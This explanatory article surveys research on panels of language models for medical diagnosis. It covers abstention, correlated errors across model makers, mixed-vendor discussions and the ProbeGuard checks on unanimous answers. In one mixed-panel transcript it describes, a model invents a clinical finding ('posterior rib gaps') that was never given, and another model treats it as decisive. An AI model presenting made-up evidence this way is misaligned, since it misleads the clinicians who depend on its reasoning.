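In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key facts from questions and added an option to decline. Human annotators judged that declining was the right choice in 78% of a sample. The model declined in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. When it did decline, it was right 71% of the time, so its main fault was declining too rarely. Removing the facts had only a small effect on models' measured uncertainty, which rose more when the researchers offered the option to decline.

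In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions after replacing the correct answer with an option that let the model avoid choosing a diagnosis. The hardest questions came from difficult cases published in a medical journal. Given three wrong diagnoses and "None of the Above", GPT-5.2, the most advanced model tested, chose "None of the Above" about half the time. When the last option was "I don't know", the model chose it only 25% of the time, and when it was "I need assistance", 20% of the time. In each version, it picked a wrong diagnosis the rest of the time.

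The wording made a difference even though all three options avoided the same mistake. A hospital that relied on a model to ask for help would therefore depend partly on how someone phrased the request. Larger models did not solve the problem. They found correct answers more often, but their ability to reject wrong ones improved more slowly, so the gap generally widened with size.

These multiple-choice tests are artificial because in practice a doctor can question the patient or order another test. Still, they suggest an advantage of measuring disagreement, which doesn't depend on any model's readiness to express doubt. If three models each choose a different diagnosis with full confidence, a program can still detect the disagreement. However, neither study was designed to test panels, and models that barely react to a missing fact might all make the same guess.

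A single model's written reasoning may also contain signs of doubt that take less computation to measure. Testoni and Calixto measured the length of two models' reasoning and counted the self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in it. A simple formula fitted to these measures predicted errors almost as well as the entropy of ten separate answers. They had to fit the formula on questions with known answers, and a model trained to reason in a different style would need a new one.

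### What a split can mean

A split vote may have several causes. The notes may lack a decisive fact, or medical knowledge may not settle the question even with every fact available. The panel's models may weigh a patient's wishes and risks differently. The split may also be random variation that would disappear if someone ran the panel again.

Research on physicians suggests how common these causes are. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments, from an OpenAI dataset, of whether a model's reply in a health conversation met a set criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For part of the dataset, other physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each conversation.

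| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| None | 13.2% |

Missing information roughly doubled the rate of disagreement among physicians, while real ambiguity had no visible effect. Perhaps physicians who know that a question is unsettled can agree that a good reply would admit it. If panels of models behave the same way, a split should first prompt a check for information missing from the notes. For the patient with chest pain, a scan or a question about recent surgery might settle more than another round of debate.

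That is far from certain, because the physicians were grading replies, not diagnosing patients. The labels also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so one can't infer the cause of a particular split from them. Some of the remaining variation may be noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread their own biopsy slides of abnormal but not clearly cancerous tissue reached the same verdict only 53% of the time. They couldn't measure such inconsistency among the HealthBench physicians, because none graded the same case twice.

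Differences in values are easier to study with cases that have no single right answer. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once, and 12 models answered each case ten times. In a typical case the physicians split about 18 to 7, but nearly all the models gave the same recommendation every time in most cases.

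How much a model's ten choices varied did not predict how divided the physicians were. The correlation between the two averaged −0.005 across the 12 models, where zero means no relationship. Sampling one model repeatedly, or giving it several specialist titles, could therefore produce a unanimous recommendation on a question that divides doctors almost evenly.

Models from different makers differed in the estimated weight they gave to four values, one of which was autonomy, the patient's right to decide. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights depend on how people label the values in each case, and they shifted when other physicians redid the labels. Still, a mixed panel could well disagree about a case where these values conflict, even if every member reads the facts correctly.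 AUROC can't score that kind of disagreement because there is no wrong answer to detect, and the useful response is to ask the patient.

The same study gives a rough idea of how noisy the models' decisions are. Three of the models changed 3% of their decisions when given the original cases again. They changed fewer than 9% when the passages about values were reworded without altering their meaning, and 23% when the meaning was reversed. An occasional dissenting vote may therefore reflect only the wording of the notes.

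### When agreement depends on who the patient is

Disagreement can also vary with details that should not affect the diagnosis. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 case descriptions with opening lines that varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. The clinical text below those lines was identical within each matched comparison. Half the cases described clear anorexia, and half were deliberately ambiguous. Ten older models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral each gave one diagnosis per case.

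The models almost always answered anorexia on the clear cases, but their agreement on the ambiguous ones depended on the patient's ethnicity. The table gives kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and the share of answers that named each of the two main diagnoses. The study uses "Latine" as a gender-neutral form of Latino and Latina. The depression figure for Asian patients is inferred from the study's overall totals.

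| Patient described as | Kappa | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 0.477 | 7.4% | 71% |
| White | 0.412 | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 0.297 | 15.6% | 62% |
| Asian | 0.127 | 46.4% | about 15% |

Agreement was also higher for women (0.453) than for men (0.307). Kappa adjusts for how common each diagnosis is, so it doesn't directly measure how many votes were split. Based on the shares in the table, two models picked at random would have given the same diagnosis in about 76% of the Latine cases but only 40% to 46% of the Asian ones.

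A hospital that sent only split votes to a clinician would therefore review Asian patients much more often than Latine patients with identical symptoms. The extra reviews might protect some Asian patients from a misdiagnosis, but they would also cause delays. Latine patients would more often receive the models' answer unchecked, and that answer was usually depression. For Latine men, the models answered anorexia only 7 times in 720. If one of these men did have anorexia, a panel of these models would probably agree on a different answer, and the hospital would not send his case to a clinician.

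The diagnosis changed with the opening lines, which is evidence of bias, but the study can't show which diagnosis was right. The researchers intended the ambiguous cases to lean towards anorexia, but the one they published describes a patient with low mood after a stressful event and no preoccupation with weight, which many clinicians might call depression. The models also had to name a single diagnosis, and their answers might have differed less by ethnicity if they could have listed several.

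An overall AUROC or escalation rate would not reveal this pattern, because frequent reviews in one group can offset rare reviews in another. To find it, a developer would have to calculate coverage and selective risk separately for each patient group, using cases with confirmed diagnoses.

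## Why models from different makers still make the same mistakes

The ten models that diagnosed the eating-disorder cases came from five companies, yet together they diagnosed Latine men with anorexia only 7 times in 720. People are usually advised to use models from several makers to avoid shared mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often the models still fail on the same patients, which researchers have measured mostly with exam questions and written cases.

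### The jury theorem

The mathematical argument for asking several advisers goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It also assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters err independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

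Independence also makes agreement strong evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the chance that a unanimous answer is right when K independent advisers are each right with probability p:

P(right, if unanimous) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^K)

For three models that are each right 90% of the time, this is 729 in 730, or 99.9%.

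A large panel of independent models should disagree often. If 20 models are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two models dissent in about 61% of cases. If a large panel rarely disagrees, either the cases are easy or the models are not independent.

### What shared errors do to a panel of three

Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of cases, and each case has only one possible wrong answer. The table compares two such panels on 10,000 cases. In the first panel, the models make errors independently. In the second, they do so on half the cases and give identical answers on the other half, where all three are right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time.

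| | Independent | Act as one on half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 7,290 | 8,145 |
| Two right, one wrong | 2,430 | 1,215 |
| One right, two wrong | 270 | 135 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 505 |
| Majority wrong | 280 (2.8%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Majority's errors with a dissenting vote | 96% | 21% |

Error correlation measures how much more often models fail on the same cases than they would by chance. It is 0 for models that fail independently and 1 for models that always fail together. In the second panel, any two models are both wrong on 5.5% of cases. That is halfway between the 1% expected by chance and the 10% expected if they always failed together, so the error correlation is 0.5.

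The correlated panel is still more accurate than a single model, which would be wrong on 1,000 cases. Correlation weakens the warning signal far more than it reduces accuracy. The models disagree on 270 of the independent panel's 280 errors, but on only 135 of the correlated panel's 640, with the other 505 being unanimous.

A majority that wins two to one is wrong 10% of the time in both panels, but a unanimous answer is wrong about 1 time in 17 in the correlated panel, compared with 1 in 730 in the other. A doctor who reviewed only the correlated panel's split votes would skip its unanimous answers, even though they are wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for the answers the doctor checked.

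Adding more models wouldn't solve this. If every new member also gave the same answer as the others on half the cases, the majority's error rate would fall towards 5% but no lower. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar lower limit from a more general statistical model, which the researchers fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. They also found that shared errors can change how many votes a panel should require before it accepts an answer.

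The example is too pessimistic in one respect. Real diagnosis has many possible wrong answers, so models can all be wrong and still disagree. If a patient has an embolism and three models answer pneumonia, heart failure and pneumonia, the vote is still split. How well disagreement works as a safety signal therefore also depends on how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer.

### An earlier test with ordinary software

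Engineers had the same hope for conventional programs decades ago. In N-version programming, people working separately write several programs for the same task, a computer runs them all, and a voting step picks the majority output. Some systems used disagreement as an alarm. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for traffic control around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if the programs' results differed.

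The method depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, then ran all the programs on a million random test cases.

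Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem even when they work separately, and the students did name similar parts as the most difficult. Some patients are likewise hard for anyone to diagnose, so even models with nothing in common would fail on some of the same patients.

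### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Language models have far more in common than those programs did. The largest measurement of their shared errors is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used published answers to multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. For every pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

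| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Twenty models also rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. The models' differences from human ratings were again strongly correlated with one another.

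More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. A shared maker adds only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, a shared maker and a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) each added about 7 points.

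A hospital that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. It could still see fewer unanimous errors than with weaker models, because accurate models make fewer errors overall. Part of the overlap in errors may also come from the multiple-choice format. Good models rule out the implausible options, so when they are wrong they tend to pick the same tempting alternative. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

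Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted error correlation into a number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

Three models with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of most of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree,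 so some of those errors are debatable.

There is less medical evidence on current models. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 32 cases from real patients, most of them with X-rays or other images. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option. In one of these cases, the text included a harmless explanation for a frightening description, but six of the seven systems ordered the same tests for serious disease.

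All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases. Each system passed only 5 to 8 cases, so all seven would be expected to fail about six of the same cases even if their failures were independent. Much of the overlap therefore reflects how hard the cases were. Doctors had picked each case because it contained something they expected to trip up a model. The researchers may sell evaluations based on the test.

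*LiveMedBench* (2026) looks more favourable to mixed panels. It compared the 100 cases on which each model scored worst and found an average Jaccard similarity (the number of cases in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.24 between models. On average, then, two models shared about 39 of their worst 100 cases. The researchers call this overlap low, and it leaves about 61 cases on which another model might do better. But random lists would overlap this much if the benchmark had about 260 cases, so if it had more, the overlap is above chance.

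### Where shared mistakes come from

One likely cause is that models learn from much of the same text. In *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients* (2025), Ilić, Marić and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek, written summaries of 45 children with genetically confirmed bone disorders. One model comes from an American company and the other from a Chinese one, but they were right and wrong on nearly the same children. The researchers suggest that both models were trained on the same medical literature. They couldn't check this because neither company publishes its full training data.

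The reported kappa of 0.95 between the models would mean that they differed on only one child. But the results for rarer and more common disorders imply that they differed on at least three, so kappa can't have been above about 0.86, which is still very high. Two human specialists, who gave a joint answer, did better. They correctly diagnosed 9 of the 16 children DeepSeek had missed. They got 8 children wrong, and DeepSeek had missed 7 of those too.

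Medical text also contains doctors' habits of thought. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a model trained on it may absorb the shortcuts that mislead clinicians. If so, the panel and the doctor who reviews its work would both miss some of the same mistakes. The paper adds that models and doctors may make the same kind of error, such as fixing on a first impression, on different cases, so a hospital has to compare its models and its doctors on the same patients.

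Another cause is that developers often build new models from existing ones. In the extreme case, as in MAI-DxO, a single base model plays several roles. A shared origin isn't always apparent from the companies' names. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

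Models also choose some wrong options for reasons that have little to do with the question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, with three options per question but without the passages needed to answer them. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. On some items, it still strongly favored particular options when Bradley removed the question and left only the options.

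Some apparent shared errors come from faults in the question or its answer key. Bradley also examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Researchers therefore need to check the key before they count unanimous errors.

### One maker or three in the same discussion

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining models from different makers helps when the models discuss a case. It used MAC, in which a supervising model oversees three "doctor" models. The doctors respond in a fixed order, and each is given the whole conversation so far and produces a ranked list of diagnoses with brief reasons. The supervisor comments on the lists and writes the final one when it judges the discussion settled, or after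 13 turns.

In the mixed team, the doctors were OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each of the other teams, one of these models played all three doctors. Every doctor received the same general instructions and no specialty, so that differences in role wouldn't obscure the effect of the maker. In the main tests, o4-mini supervised all the teams.

The first benchmark was RareBench, with about 500 rare disease cases. The table shows how often the right diagnosis came first (Recall@1) or appeared in the top ten (Recall@10).

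| | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.81% | 53.07% |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 32.73% | 52.33% |
| Gemini alone | 37.58% | 56.41% |
| Three Gemini doctors | 36.63% | 51.93% |
| Claude alone | 29.35% | 55.42% |
| Three Claude doctors | 33.32% | 57.06% |
| Mixed team | 39.31% | 61.35% |

The mixed team scored highest on both measures, but it led Gemini alone by only 1.7 points at Recall@1. The lead is even smaller when calculated from the scores on RareBench's three subsets, at a net five cases. The team ranked the right diagnosis first in four more cases than Gemini in MME (out of 40) and three more in HMS (out of 88), but two fewer in LIRICAL (out of roughly 370). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The lead of about 25 cases at Recall@10 is more convincing. As with Zöller and colleagues' pooled lists, mixing models improved the shortlist more than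 the first choice.

Copies of one model sometimes did worse than the model alone. On HMS, Gemini alone included the right diagnosis in its top ten for 62 of 88 cases, while a team of three copies of Gemini acting as doctors did so for 52. Yuan and colleagues think that identical models reinforce one another's mistakes or move together away from a correct initial diagnosis. Copies with different roles might have done better, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

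### Cases rescued and cases lost

Yuan and colleagues also counted the cases that only the mixed team solved and those that only the best single model or same-maker team solved. On MME, they report that the mixed team solved 22.5% of cases that the best single model had missed, and missed none that it had solved. Those figures match Claude's score, but the best single model was Gemini, whose score implies a net gain of 17.5%. On the other datasets, the mixed team missed 6.8% to 14.1% of cases that the single model or same-maker team had solved, but it gained more cases than it lost.

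Some of these gains and losses may be random. The researchers set the models to vary their answers, so running Gemini twice would also have rescued some cases and lost others. They didn't measure how many.

The published discussions show how a correct answer can spread or disappear. In one MME case, a child had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal chest. The right diagnosis was a rare syndrome that causes gaps in the ribs. The o4-mini doctor left it out, but the Gemini doctor listed it third, and all three doctors later ranked it first. A team of three o4-mini doctors never found it on the same case.

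The case description in the transcript mentioned only "abnormal thorax morphology", but the Gemini doctor later cited "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a finding in this patient, and the Claude doctor repeated it as decisive evidence. The diagnosis was right and o4-mini had already ranked it first, but part of the final certainty was based on evidence that no one had given the models.

In an HMS case, by contrast, mixing models from different makers removed a correct answer. The patient had stretch marks, abnormal blood fats and signs of kidney damage. The o4-mini doctor began with the right diagnosis, a scarring disease of the kidney's filters called focal segmental glomerulosclerosis. The Gemini doctor ranked it sixth, and the Claude doctor dropped it in favour of hormonal and metabolic diseases. By its next turn, o4-mini had dropped it too, whereas a panel of three o4-mini doctors ranked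 it first throughout. A clinician who saw only the mixed panel's last round would have had no sign that any model had proposed the disease.

Merging the models' separate lists might have avoided that loss. Under Barabucci and colleagues' scoring rule, o4-mini's first-place ranking would have been enough to keep the kidney disease near the top. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their discussions with this simpler kind of mixed panel.

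### How much of the gain comes from mixing makers

On the second benchmark, 165 DiagnosisArena cases published in 2024, the mixed team had almost no advantage. It put the right diagnosis first in 60 cases, compared with 59 for a team of three o4-mini doctors. Gemini alone did so in 33 cases, and a team of three Gemini doctors did so in 56. That gain is hard to attribute to discussion among copies of Gemini, because the team's supervisor was o4-mini, a model from a different maker that solved 53 cases by itself. The supervisor wrote the final list of diagnoses.

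The choice of supervisor also affected accuracy on MME. Three o4-mini doctors put the right diagnosis first in 15% of cases under an o4-mini supervisor and in 32.5% under a Gemini supervisor. The mixed team was still the most accurate under each of the three supervisors, at 40% to 42.5%. It beat the best same-maker team by only two or three of the 40 cases under o4-mini and Gemini, and by six under Claude.

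The scoring adds some doubt because o4-mini judged whether the diagnoses matched the reference answers while also serving as a doctor and the supervisor. To check the scoring, the researchers had a physician review the HMS answers and used a separate program to match diagnoses to standard disease names. By the program's scoring, the mixed team still led overall, with a Recall@1 of 22.99% compared with 21.38% for Gemini alone.

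The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that a mixed team produces a better shortlist for rare diseases than copies of one model, but weak evidence that it produces a better first diagnosis. The researchers call for flags that alert users when the models disagree strongly, but they didn't test whether disagreement predicted the team's errors.

### A 15-model vote on legal questions

A test from outside medicine shows how little a large mixed panel can gain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, well above the models' average of about 75%. But the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% on its own, and three others also beat the vote. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with 75% accuracy would have been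 right about 98% of the time.

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to these shared errors. The errors probably explain much of it, but the panel also included models that scored below 0.60. Groups of doctors also do worse than their best member when skill varies too much.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the group "knows" the answer but a vote can't recover it. Even when one model is right, a doctor given 15 conflicting answers would still have to work out which to believe.

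All 15 models missed the same five questions, and the likely causes differed. One question depended on a government resolution that the researchers hadn't supplied. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tend to avoid. Another concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree, and the last was ambiguous. Clinical notes can have similar gaps, such as a missing scan report, and another model given the same notes would lack that report too.

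## How to test an answer on which every vote agrees

When all the votes are the same, counting them can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Other evidence might, such as the reasons behind the votes or whether the answer changes when it is challenged. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a system called ProbeGuard that collects both kinds of evidence and uses them to decide which unanimous answers to release and which to send to a clinician.

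In each run, ProbeGuard gets its votes by asking one small model the same question eight times. These votes are less independent than votes from different models, so the system probably produces more unanimous errors than a mixed panel would. Wang and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and repeated some of the tests with two other models of about that size, Llama 3.1 8B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. All the tests used multiple-choice exam questions.

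### Eight answers and a search

ProbeGuard adds its checks to MA-RAG, a system that Wu, Tang and colleagues presented in *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026). This is a different team from the one behind TAGS. In MA-RAG, a language model first writes eight answers with reasons. If all eight agree, MA-RAG returns that answer. If they differ, the model turns the points in dispute into search queries, and a program fetches passages from a collection of medical texts. The model then answers eight more times, with the passages and its earlier answers in the prompt. The cycle repeats until all eight answers agree or the eighth round ends.

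The version ProbeGuard uses raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedQA from 71.1% to 77.0%. Across seven medical benchmarks, it raised average accuracy from 55.4% to 61.0%, compared with 56.7% for a plain vote without searching.

The design uses disagreement to find where the model lacks knowledge, so a mistake that appears in all eight first answers never triggers a search.

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

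Wang and colleagues counted the questions on which all eight first-round answers agreed, and how many of those answers were wrong.

| Benchmark | Unanimous in round one | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 answers that were unanimous in the first round were wrong. If the system gets 77% of the whole test right, it makes about 290 errors, so roughly a third of its errors are unanimous in the first round. A doctor who reviewed only the questions with a split first round would check 41% of the test and miss that third.

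On MedXpertQA, unanimous answers were right 21% of the time, about the same as the accuracy Wu and colleagues had reported for all of its questions (21.2%), so unanimity was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

Agreement at the end of the discussion did not help identify correct answers on any benchmark. On MedQA it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.512, close to guessing, because MA-RAG keeps going until the answers agree, so nearly every question ends with the same score whether the answer is right or wrong. In later rounds, MA-RAG also prompts the model for a response "towards lower entropy", which in effect tells it to converge. Agreement in the first round, before either effect, was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.677. The number of rounds also helped predict errors, since the error rate rose from 13.4% for questions settled in round one to 58.2% for those settled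 in round four.

A better model would make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put general-knowledge and science questions to models of different sizes, sampling 15 answers per question. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while errors repeated in every sample were about as common or slightly more common.

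Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On MMLU-Pro questions from many subjects, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 75% of the time with reasoning on and 60% with it off. Reasoning also made wrong answers less common, so it doesn't necessarily increase the total number of unanimous errors. MA-RAG turns reasoning off when the model answers, so ProbeGuard's results may not carry over to the reasoning models that hospitals would probably use now.

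### Comparing the reasons behind the votes

One of ProbeGuard's two tests checks whether the eight explanations support one another. Wang and colleagues expect the explanations to give the same medical fact each time if the model has learned the answer, and a different justification in each sample if the model is wrong. The test is meant to detect patterns like Wang and Yang's atropine example, with its three incompatible explanations for one drug.

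A program takes the last five sentences of each explanation and keeps up to three that contain a word or phrase such as "therefore", "correct" or "most likely". A separate language model then compares these conclusions in pairs, estimating the probability that the first implies the second and the probability that the second implies the first. The program takes the lower probability for each pair and averages these values over all 28 pairs. A high average means the conclusions support one another.

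Among unanimous answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, only a little better than guessing. One likely reason is that the last sentences of an explanation mostly restate the chosen option. In Wang and colleagues' published example, the extracted conclusion is only that option C best describes what an antibody does. Three explanations of atropine could contradict one another in the middle and still end with the same sentence.

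Wrong answers can also share a reason. In one MedQA question, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, and all eight explanations relied on that typical pattern. None considered the week in hospital, which pointed to the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*. A check for matching reasons could easily have passed the wrong answer.

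### Searching for evidence against the answer

The other test reverses MA-RAG's search. It has three steps:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict the unanimous answer.
2. The program uses them to fetch up to eight passages from the same medical texts.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with those passages in the prompt. The instructions ask it to re-examine the answer critically, but to change it only if the evidence justifies doing so.

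The keep rate is the share of new answers that match the original. For the stroke patient, one query was about common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. All eight new answers changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, so the keep rate was zero.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as flipped if the majority of the new answers no longer supported it. Most wrong unanimous answers didn't flip, but across MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, 14.0% to 26.5% of them did, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. To find out what caused the flips, they also repeated the MedQA test with parts of the challenge removed or replaced.

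| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Critical instruction and counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Critical instruction only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Critical instruction and unrelated passages | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral instruction and counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The passages clearly caused the changes, because asking the model to reconsider without giving it anything new to read changed none of the 746 majority answers. A sceptical prompt alone may therefore fail to expose a shared mistake.

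The comparison doesn't show that the passages have to argue against the answer, because the unrelated passages came from searches for other questions and nobody tried an ordinary search on the same topic. MA-RAG had retrieved nothing for these questions, so any article on pneumonia in hospital might have been enough in the stroke patient's case.

A flip alone is also a weak sign of error. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers flipped, but so did about 27 of the 646 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the flips were false alarms. If a hospital sent only the flipped answers to a clinician, the error rate among the remaining unanimous answers would be about 12.2%, compared with 13.4% among all unanimous answers. The keep rate is more informative because it also counts partial changes, such as three new answers out of eight. Its AUROC among unanimous answers was 0.642 on MedQA and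 ranged from 0.638 to 0.729 across the models and benchmarks in the study.

How readily answers flip depends on the model, so a hospital couldn't use a cutoff from a system that uses a different model. With Llama 3.1 8B, 54.2% of wrong unanimous answers flipped in one of the tests, but up to 28.3% of correct ones did too.

### How much the new signals add

The two tests work better together, with an AUROC of 0.685 on unanimous MedQA answers. The average probability that the model had assigned to the words of its own answer did almost as well, at 0.680, without any search or extra sampling. Combining it with the two tests raised the AUROC to 0.730, so the tests add some information beyond that probability. However, the search and the new answers added a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds that MA-RAG needed to answer.

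Across the whole benchmark, the answer's word probabilities scored 0.400, worse than guessing. For all questions, Wang and colleagues built a "process score" from 34 measurements of the discussion, such as how quickly the answers converged, how long a minority view lasted and whether the explanations matched. It doesn't include the counter-evidence test. The table compares its AUROC with that of first-round agreement.

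| Base model and benchmark | First-round agreement | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 0.677 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro medicine | 0.698 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 0.640 | 0.659 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, MedQA | 0.766 | 0.775 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, MMLU-Pro medicine | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 0.781 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro medicine | 0.736 | 0.782 |

The gain is small with Qwen and HuatuoGPT and somewhat larger with Llama. With Qwen on MedQA, the gain seems to come from the explanations rather than the history of the votes. When the researchers left out the measurements of the explanations, the score fell to 0.682, practically the same as the score for the entropy of the first eight answers (0.681). Leaving out any other group of measurements left the score unchanged or slightly improved it. A developer who wants a warning signal for the whole question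 set could therefore record the first-round votes, compare the explanations and ignore the rest of the discussion.

### Choosing a cutoff with a limit on errors

A score only ranks the answers, so a hospital still has to choose a cutoff above which the system may answer by itself. ProbeGuard chooses the cutoff with a general statistical method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The user sets a tolerable error rate, such as 15%, and how often the method may wrongly approve a cutoff with a higher error rate, such as 5% of the time. The method then tests possible cutoffs on held-out questions with known answers.

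Wang and colleagues split the questions at random into two halves, one for choosing the cutoff and one for checking it. On MedQA, each half has about 373 unanimous questions. They tested 20 cutoffs, which would let the system answer the top-scoring 5% of these questions, the top 10%, and so on up to all of them. For each cutoff they calculated

p = the chance of E or fewer errors in n questions, if each answer had a 15% chance of being wrong

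where n is the number of questions above the cutoff and E is the number that the system got wrong. This is a binomial test, the same calculation that gives the chance of seeing very few heads in a series of coin tosses. If p is tiny, luck is a poor explanation for the low error count, and the true error rate is probably below 15%.

Testing many cutoffs makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each test has to be strict. ProbeGuard runs 20 tests on the unanimous questions and 20 on those where the answers converged later, and divides the 5% allowance among all 40, so each p must be at most 0.00125. Suppose 200 questions lie above a cutoff. An error rate of 15% would produce about 30 wrong answers, but the cutoff passes only with 15 or fewer, because p is about 0.0010 with 15 errors and about 0.0021 with 16. Among the cutoffs that pass, ProbeGuard uses the one that answers the most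 questions. Questions that never reach agreement go to a clinician.

With the error rate limited to 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. These figures are averages over 50 random splits, and the error rate stayed within the limit in every split. At these rates, ProbeGuard would answer about 413 of the 746 unanimous questions, with 37 errors. Those 413 questions make up about 32% of the whole benchmark. Clinicians would receive the other 333 unanimous questions, and the system's answer would be wrong on about 63 of them, or roughly one in five.

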